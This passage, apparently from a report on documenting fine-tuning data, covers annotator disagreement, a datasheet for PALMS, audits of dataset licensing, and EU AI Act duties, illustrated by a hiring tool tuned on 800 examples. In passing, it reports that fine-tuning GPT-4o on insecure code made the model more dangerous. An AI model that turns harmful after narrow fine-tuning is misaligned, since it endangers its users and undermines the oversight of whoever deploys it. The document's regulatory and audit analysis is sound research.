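Rules for ties and disputes can even reverse a label. Suppose three people score two answers from 1 to 5. Two give answer A one point more than answer B, and the third gives B three points more than A. A majority vote makes A the preferred answer, but B's average score is a third of a point higher. A developer who discards disputed pairs would drop the example. Depending on the rule, the same three judgements would lead DPO to train the model towards A, towards B or not on this pair at all.

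In a related field, hate-speech datasets vary widely in how they settle disagreements between annotators. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of these datasets, found that 48 used a simple majority, 27 brought in additional annotators, eight held meetings and nine discarded some disputed items. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that developers should release each annotator's preferences without combining them, and should choose annotators who reflect the population they want the model to serve.

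Releasing individual labels with details of each annotator's background can reveal who the annotators are, especially in a small project. With four annotators, age and nationality may be enough to identify someone. A developer can publish a summary of the annotators' backgrounds and keep the individual details for auditors.

The record should also name the models that wrote the two answers, because Jürß and Liò were much better at identifying the hidden bias in a dataset when they knew which model had written it.

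### A datasheet for PALMS

PALMS is a useful test because its example set is tiny and its paper is unusually detailed. The table is a short datasheet filled in from what Solaiman and Dennison published.

| Field | Published | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and funding | To fit GPT-3's behaviour to a chosen set of values, for research; funded by OpenAI | – |
| Policy | Positions and reasons for eight categories | Who approved them, and which one each example serves |
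| Contents | 80 question-and-answer pairs; seven questions and five answers printed | 73 questions and 75 answers |
| Writers | The researchers wrote the questions and outlines; a hired professional wrote the answers | The writer's background |
| Drafting | Full writing guidelines and five outlines | The other five outlines, and whether any model helped |
| Sources | The guidelines encourage snippets from Wikipedia | Which answers contain them |
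| Revisions | 70 examples, then ten more after one round of evaluation | What the researchers changed in the writer's answers |
| Training | Passes, batch sizes, learning rates and loss weights | Random seed and checkpoint identifier |
| Testing | All 40 test questions, average ratings, and the raters' gender, race and age | How many raters there were and how often they agreed |
| Version, hash and licence | – | All three |
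| Distribution | Broad questions and their answers withheld under a data policy | The reason for the policy |
| Maintenance | – | Any plan for corrections |

Several gaps appear only when a reader compares the paper's parts. For example, the main text describes a writer who composed the answers, but according to the guidelines, writers receive an answer and rewrite it. An outsider can't tell whether there were drafts that the paper doesn't describe or the guidelines come from another project.

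The guidelines also call for 100 to 400 words and no contractions. The published answer about beauty has 84 words, and one about an abusive spouse contains "don't". The question about beauty appears in two wordings, one of which also covers what makes a person ugly. These differences are trivial, but without a version number or hash, nobody can tell which wording GPT-3 was trained on.

A more interesting mismatch concerns the question "My spouse hit me. How do I cover the scar?" The outline covers only medical advice and says to refer the user to a licensed professional. The finished answer doesn't mention doctors, but treats the question as one about safety and suggests contacting the police or a domestic violence hotline. This fits the position on abuse and is probably better. A note of who departed from the outline and why would have helped future writers. The answer also gives the hotline's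 phone number, which someone should check from time to time.

Outsiders can't fully check the results because most of the examples are unpublished. Solaiman and Dennison's main evidence that the new behaviour carried over to new questions is that most test questions were unlike any in the training set. Outsiders would need all 80 training questions to confirm this, and only seven are public. They also can't check the 75 unpublished answers for factual errors, political slant or text copied from Wikipedia. The researchers chose which examples to print, so the five good answers aren't a random sample and can't be used to estimate the quality of the rest.

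The information about raters is more useful. Of the people who scored the models' answers, 74% were white and none was over 54, so a reader can see that the study doesn't show how older people would judge them. By comparison, more than half of the datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* (78) report no annotator demographics.

### How well do developers document their data?

In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) audited 1,858 fine-tuning datasets in 44 popular collections, including LIMA and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They compared the licences shown on three hosting sites with those they found in papers, code repositories and dataset pages.

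| Site | No licence shown | Licence category too permissive |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% |

After their search, only about 30% of the datasets still had no licence. In many cases, then, the makers had chosen one, but it didn't appear where users would look.

The last column includes some restricted datasets for which the site showed no licence, so it overstates how often a site displayed a wrong one. The auditors found 432 datasets limited to non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face listed 122 of these (28%) as available for commercial use and showed no licence for another 217 (50%). One common cause was contributors mistaking the licence on a project's code for the licence on its data. The count of restricted datasets is debatable because it includes data generated with OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms forbid using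 the output to build competing models, but it is unclear whether those terms bind third parties.

Newer work shows no sign of improvement. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which 74.7% of all datasets on Hugging Face had no recognisable licence. The paper also traces 232,270 chains in which a dataset trained a model and an application then used that model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. One popular text-processing model has a permissive licence, but nine of its 21 listed training datasets have no declared licence and three require derived works to keep the same conditions.

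Popular datasets appear in many chains, so the 62.3% isn't the share of datasets with a problem. This concentration also makes the problem easier to fix, since the top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence was trained on unlicensed data.

A dataset can also have a licence label but lack the licence text. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined datasets labelled with one of three common permissive licences and found that 96.5% lacked the full licence text. Only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. This is less serious than having no permission at all, and the maker can correct it by adding a file. But the text contains the conditions that users must meet, so a label alone leaves their rights uncertain.

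The link from dataset to model is documented even less well. *Don't Trust the Label* reports that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets, and developers who declare a dataset need not specify which version they used. The audits of licence chains cover only models with declared datasets, and nobody knows whether the others follow licences better or worse.

Licences are only one part of a record. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) checked public datasets for the kinds of information a datasheet requests. Dataset makers most often described how to use the data and why they had made it. Collection and processing were covered least, and many datasets had no information about these stages. For a behaviour-shaping set, these are the stages at which people choose what the model should learn.

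### Publication or restricted access

A developer may have good reason not to publish every example, because someone who reads the refusals in the set can see which dangerous requests they leave out. LIMA's few refusal examples, for instance, left the model weak on requests that only implied malicious intent. But people can also find such weaknesses by testing the model, so secrecy gives limited protection. There is little direct evidence on how much a published set helps an attacker.

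Publishing test questions has a clearer drawback, because other developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. All 40 PALMS test questions are public, so a recent model's score on them would be hard to interpret. A developer can avoid this by publishing some sample questions and keeping the actual test private.

Another concern is that a competitor could copy in seconds a set that, like NADA, took experts a year to make. A licence may forbid this, but its terms often disappear as others reuse the data. Jewitt and colleagues found that, in the chains where every licence was known, requirements to share derived works on the same terms survived from dataset to application only 4.7% of the time.

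Restricted access can meet many of these concerns. The developer publishes the policy, instructions, example counts, test results and hash, but shows the examples only to auditors who agree to keep them confidential. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that the file is the one the developer described. Some hosting sites support access controls, and the Mozilla Foundation (2026) announced a feature for its data platform that lets users request access to a dataset.

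This arrangement takes little work with a small set, because the auditor can read every example. But the auditor also needs permission to train on the examples, access to the base model, and the right to publish unfavourable findings. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, outsiders have reason to doubt a favourable report. Other researchers also lose the chance to notice something the auditor missed, which matters because even experts often fail to predict what a set will teach.

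Developers can also withhold less. The printed PALMS examples include the sensitive ones about abuse and infidelity, while the two known questions from the withheld part are about housing in San Francisco and a statistical method. Publishing more questions like those two would probably help an attacker very little, and it would let outsiders check whether the test questions were new.

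## What do transparency and conformity rules require of fine-tuning data?

Until recently, developers could decide for themselves what to record and publish about their training data, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 limits that choice. The Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and another for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and medical devices.

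Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical records and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of high-risk systems must also show that their data meets certain standards. A provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name.

### What applies in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities those rules depend on weren't ready. It didn't change the dates for general-purpose models.

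| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation and public summary, new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| The same, models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Data and documentation rules for high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

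A hiring tool therefore doesn't have to meet the Act's data rules yet. Some tools will be exempt for longer, because the rules won't apply to a system already on the market in December 2027 until its design changes significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) It isn't clear whether retraining a tool on a new example set counts as such a change. A company could argue that it doesn't, because the tool's structure and purpose stay the same. A regulator could reply that the examples determine how the tool treats people, and so are part of its design.

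Companies also lack the standards that would make compliance easier to show. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only the one on quality management was out, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The standards on datasets and bias were still in development.

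Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. The Omnibus mentions refusal training as a possible safeguard, so a set of demonstrated refusals could help a provider comply. The provider would still need evidence that the safeguards work, and refusals in the training data aren't enough to show that.

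### What providers of general-purpose models must disclose

The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, that amount of computation is typical of a model with about a billion parameters trained on a large dataset.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four main duties for providers of these models. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

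The technical documentation is the more useful record of fine-tuning data. It must include the training methods, the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* also requires the origin of the data, the number of data points, how the provider selected them, and how it checked for biases and unsuitable sources. The amount of detail depends on the model's size and risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe their alignment and fine-tuning. A regulator could use this documentation to investigate which behaviours a preference dataset rewards, but providers hand it over only when the authorities request it, and they don't have to publish it.

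The public summary follows the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, but different kinds of fine-tuning data go in different parts of it.

| Data | Section | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations or preference labels commissioned from people | 2.6 | A description in words |
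| Answers or feedback from another AI model | 2.5 | The model's name, if it is on the market, or a description |
| A free public dataset, such as UltraFeedback | 2.1 | Its name if it is large, otherwise a general description |
| A private dataset from a supplier, not licensed from rightsholders | 2.2 | Its name if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Users' conversations with the provider's models | 2.4 | Whether the provider trained on them, and which services they came from |

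Providers disclose little about small datasets in this format. A public dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. If a provider used a trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 30 billion, nearly 400 times the length of all the answers in UltraFeedback. The provider also reports the total amount of text in one of three bands: under a billion tokens, a billion to ten trillion, or more than ten trillion. It doesn't have to reveal the mixture of data, so a reader can't tell whether it shaped the model's behaviour with 1,000 demonstrations or two million.

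Fine-tuning data can be easier to see when a provider releases several versions of one model. If the versions' summaries differ, each needs to cover only the data used to make that version, with a link to the original model's summary. The 3% threshold would then presumably apply to a much smaller total, so even a modest public dataset could be named.

The template has no field for the policy behind a set of examples or the instructions annotators received. The Commission designed it mainly to help people enforce copyright, data protection and similar rights, and deliberately let providers keep their exact curation methods secret. The template is therefore a poor tool for checking values, even when a provider fills it in honestly.

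Providers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Fines weren't yet possible then, but they can now reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. More summaries have appeared since, including the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for version 1.5 of its Apertus model.

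### A hiring tool tuned on 800 examples

Suppose a company licenses a general-purpose model and fine-tunes it to screen job applications. Its recruiters write 800 demonstrations, each with a job description, an application, and an answer that assesses the applicant and recommends whether to offer an interview. The demonstrations average 1,000 tokens, and training makes ten passes over them.

The company almost certainly doesn't become the provider of a new general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes one when its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model of fixed size, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens processed. Ten passes over 800,000 tokens process eight million tokens. If pretraining used six trillion, as it did for the smaller Olmo 3 model, the threshold is two trillion,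 or 250,000 times as many.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that doesn't know how much computing power was used to train the original model can use a fixed threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the model poses systemic risk. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on eight million tokens would need about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the lower threshold.

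These numbers make the legal test look more certain than it is. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, describes the underlying question as whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Computing power is only a rough indicator of this. For example, fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it more dangerous with a tiny fraction of the compute used for pretraining. Whoever did this would have no duties as a model provider on a strict reading of the threshold, but they might if the test is the effect on risk. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

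If the company did become a provider, its duties would cover only the modification. Its public summary would name the original model and describe the 800 examples. The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that when that developer fine-tunes its own model, the result counts as the same model at a later stage. The developer must still keep its public summary up to date.

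However, the company does become the provider of a high-risk system. The Act classifies tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The Act exempts systems that do minor tasks, such as tidying up a document, but not if they profile people, and assessing applicants is clearly profiling.

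Having a recruiter make the final decision doesn't change a system's classification either. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 confirm this for human involvement in general, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The same legal blog gives the example of an ordinary employer becoming a provider by building an agent to sift CVs.

### Which data rules a small set makes easier

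The Act's data rules, given on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, cover the design, collection and required quality of training, validation and test data. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, so the 800 examples clearly count.

That definition may leave a gap. If the company put three of the examples in the model's prompt instead, as URIAL did, the examples wouldn't change any parameters. On a literal reading, they wouldn't be training data, even if they affected the tool's answers in much the same way. The Act would still require the company to test the tool and manage its risks.

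Article 10 requires the provider to keep track of where its data came from. With 800 new examples, the company can record who wrote each one and whether a model helped. If the recruiters adapted real applications, the company must also record why it originally collected that personal data, and data protection law may restrict its reuse. Inventing applicants avoids most of this problem, though recruiters may leave out the unusual career histories that real people have.

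Annotation is also manageable at this size. The recruiters' recommendations serve as labels, and two recruiters can assess all 800 applications separately, then discuss their disagreements. The future European data standard will probably treat annotation as a separate task. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025), the head of the working group outlined a draft with separate chapters for raw data and annotations. The annotation chapter covers both bias and deliberate sabotage.

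The company must also state what its data is supposed to measure. Here the answers measure what its recruiters would recommend, which isn't the same as who would do the job well. A small set written from an explicit policy makes it easy to see that the company assumes the first indicates the second. Thousands of past hiring decisions would instead mix the recruiters' stated criteria with whatever habits and prejudices affected those decisions.

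Relevance is also easy to achieve, since every example can be about a job the company offers. The data must also suit the place and setting where the company will use the tool. This is simple with 800 examples if the company recruits for one kind of work in one country, but much harder if it recruits in ten languages.

The data must be as complete and free of errors as possible. One person can check all 800 examples in about three weeks. This makes mistakes easier to find but may also raise the legal standard, because a company with 800 examples can't claim that reading them all was impossible, as a developer with 800,000 could.

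### Which rules a small set makes harder

Article 10 also requires the data to be sufficiently representative of the people the system will assess. A small set has few examples of any group that makes up a small share of applicants, which limits what the company can learn from the required bias examination.

Suppose the examples recommend an interview for about 30% of applicants. The table shows how much one group's rate would have to differ from everyone else's for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

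| Group's share of the 800 | Examples in the group | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 6 percentage points |
| 10% | 80 | 11 percentage points |
| 3% | 24 | 19 percentage points |

Even if the examples recommended 15% of the smallest group instead of 30%, the company couldn't rule out chance. The problem is worse for combined groups, because 20 kinds of job, two sexes and five age bands make 200 combinations, with an average of four examples each.

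Since the recruiters write the examples, they can correct some of this when they design the set. They could write 400 applications and include each one twice, under different names but with the same recommendation. Names would then have no connection with the recommendations, but the set would contain only half as many distinct careers as 800 separate applications.

It's also unclear what "representative" means for invented examples. It could mean that the set should match the proportions of the people who apply, or that it should contain enough examples of each group for the tool to treat them properly, which means including more from small groups than their share of applicants. Article 10 gives some support to both readings. It requires the data to have appropriate statistical properties with regard to the people concerned, but what counts as appropriate depends on the system's purpose.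 The second reading seems more sensible for a small set, because proportional sampling could leave a group with almost no examples.

Article 10 allows a combination of datasets to meet the quality requirements together, so a larger validation set could fill some of the gaps left by the company's 800 examples. But the test data must be independent of the training data to be useful. If the same recruiters write both from the same templates, the tool may pass by recognising their style. Under the draft European standard, test data should be independent in meaning.

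The company must also consider whether 800 examples are enough. It could train on 200, 400 and 800 examples, then see whether results on separate test applications level off. It should measure the fairness and accuracy of the recommendations as well as whether they have the right format.

### Testing the tool for bias

The company also needs to test the trained tool, and it can run many more tests than it has examples. Suppose it runs each of 2,000 invented applications twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and changes nothing else. If the recommendation changes in 100 of these pairs, an unbiased tool would favour the man in about 50 of them. A split of 65 to 35 would be three standard deviations from this, which is good evidence of bias, even though the overall interview rates for men and women would differ by only 1.5 percentage points.

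A test of names misses other sources of bias. For example, the tool might mark down applicants for career breaks, which are more common among women. To find such effects, the company may need real applications and information about the applicants. Some of that information, such as ethnicity, health and religion, falls into special categories that EU law protects more strictly than ordinary personal data such as sex and age.

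The Omnibus moved the rules for using these categories into a new Article 4a, which already applies, so companies can start checking for bias before December 2027. A provider can use such data only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work. It must also restrict access to the data, keep it in-house, and delete it once the bias is corrected. The provider should store its test methods and results separately, because it will need the results for its documentation after the data is deleted.

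There is little guidance on when these conditions are met. Davenport's group was not drafting a standard for them, partly because nobody knew how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary".

### What the company can't know about the base model

The 800 examples are a tiny part of the data that determines how the tool behaves. The developer's pretraining and post-training data could also affect how the tool judges an application. For instance, if annotators preferred confident answers, the tool might make firm recommendations where a careful recruiter would express doubt. The company cannot check this from its own examples.

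Whether Article 10 covers the base model's data is one of the most important open questions for companies that fine-tune. Its rules apply to the training data used to develop a high-risk system, which, read broadly, includes everything the base model learned from. That reading protects applicants better, because a bias harms them equally whether it came from pretraining or from the 800 fine-tuning examples. But hardly any company could comply, because no one could show that trillions of words from the web were relevant to hiring or as free of errors as possible.

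On a narrower reading, the rules cover only the data that the company itself uses for training and testing. This reading fits the Act's structure better, since the Act gives the model's developer separate duties to document the original data. But a company could then satisfy Article 10 with 800 careful examples while its tool relied on biases from elsewhere, though it would still have to deal with known risks under the Act's other requirements. The Commission must publish guidelines on how to apply Article 10, which may answer the question.

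Even on the narrow reading, the company needs information about the base model. The provider of a general-purpose model must tell the company what type of data it used, where the data came from, and how it selected and cleaned the data. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, the list of documentation required for authorities includes methods for detecting biases in the data, but the list for companies that build on the model does not. Neither list requires the provider to hand over its preference pairs.

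The company can ask the model's supplier for more in their contract. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the supplier of a model used in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

Article 25 exempts suppliers of open-source tools from the written agreement, but not suppliers of open general-purpose models, even though most of those model suppliers are exempt from documenting their models under Article 53. A company that downloads a model from a website usually has no contract with the developer beyond a standard licence. It is unclear from the text whether that licence and the published documentation count as a sufficient agreement, or whether the developer must do more when a provider asks.

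The original supplier can also refuse to help turn its AI system into a high-risk one if it has clearly stated that customers may not do this. The company should therefore read the supplier's terms before its recruiters write any examples. If the terms forbid use in hiring, the company may have no right to documentation and may also be in breach of contract.

### How the company would pass the conformity assessment

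Before it puts the tool into use, the company must prepare technical documentation under Article 11 of the Act. Annex IV lists the required contents, which include "datasheets" describing the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training examples. The company must also explain how it used or modified models from other suppliers, and include dated and signed test reports. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form, which the Commission must create.

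The company then carries out the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. For hiring, Article 43 prescribes internal control, which means that the company assesses itself:

1. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the tool complies with the rules on data, accuracy, human oversight and so on.
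3. It checks that the way it designed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool in use, match the documentation.

After this, the company signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. It doesn't have to do any of this until December 2027, because the Omnibus postponed the provider's duty to carry out the assessment, although it didn't postpone Article 43 itself.

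Among the high-risk uses that the Act lists, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may currently need an outside assessor, called a notified body. Their providers can choose to assess the systems themselves, under a procedure called internal control, if they have applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, they must use a notified body. AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure for the product.

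So no one outside the company has to read the 800 examples before the tool is used on applicants. An authority can demand the documentation later, and a small set would be easier to investigate. But self-assessment works only if the company looks hard for faults in its own work. A company that wants stronger evidence can hire an independent auditor, although the Act doesn't require one.

The company must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the tool. A change is substantial if the company didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or the tool's purpose. If the recruiters later replace 20 of the 800 examples, they change only 2.5% of the set, but a 2% change had a drastic effect in the dispatcher experiment. The number of changed examples is therefore a poor guide to whether a change is substantial, and the company should compare the tool's behaviour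 before and after.

A provider could also describe routine updates in the original assessment, with limits on how far test results may move. Changes within those limits would then count as planned. It is uncertain whether regulators will accept this for fine-tuning. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation in June 2026.

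### California and China

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The law counts fine-tuning as training. The summary must include the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points and the types of label. Developers must also disclose whether the data contains personal information or copyrighted material, and whether they used synthetic data.

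Unlike the EU guidelines, the Californian law has no threshold for computing power. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model can count as a developer if the fine-tuning materially changes how the model works, so training on 800 examples might be enough to qualify. But the law covers only systems meant for the public. It probably wouldn't cover a tool that only the company's own recruiters use, but it might cover a chatbot that interviews applicants.

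China regulates annotation more directly. Its 2023 measures on generative AI services apply to fine-tuning as well as pretraining. Providers must write clear rules for annotators, train the annotators and check samples of their work. Two formally voluntary national standards, GB/T 45652 on training data and GB/T 45674 on annotation, took effect in November 2025 and go into more detail. Like the Californian law, the 2023 measures cover services for the public, so they would probably not apply to the company's internal tool.

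Chinese standards have also used exact numbers, unlike Article 10. TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, called for people to check at least 4,000 random items of training data and find at least 96% of them acceptable. It also required a reviewer to approve every safety annotation. The hiring company's whole set is only a fifth the size of that sample, so the company could check every example. A 96% threshold would be weak for so small a set, because it would allow 32 unacceptable examples. Such a rule suits large collections, where a few bad items in every hundred may have little effect.

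### What ISO standards can prove

Companies often cite international standards as evidence that they handle data responsibly. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage AI, including procedures for recording where data came from and setting requirements for its quality. An independent body can certify that an organisation meets the standard.

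Such a certificate is reasonable evidence that the hiring company has these procedures and was following them when the auditors visited. It doesn't certify the tool or the 800 examples, and the auditors may never have looked at either. Under the standard, the company decides much of what counts as good data for its purposes. The standard also isn't harmonised under the AI Act, so following it creates no presumption that the company complies with Article 10.

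One part of the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality defines measures such as accuracy, completeness, balance and representativeness. Other parts set requirements for managing data quality and describe how to organise the work, including labelling. The company could use the measures to report, for example, what share of its examples have missing fields, or how closely the ages of its invented applicants match those of its real ones.

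These measures make claims about a dataset more precise, but someone still has to choose the comparison group and decide what score is good enough. They also can't detect side effects like those that Ye and colleagues' ordinary-looking datasets produced. The hiring company's dataset could score well on every quality measure and still produce a tool that treats some applicants unfairly.
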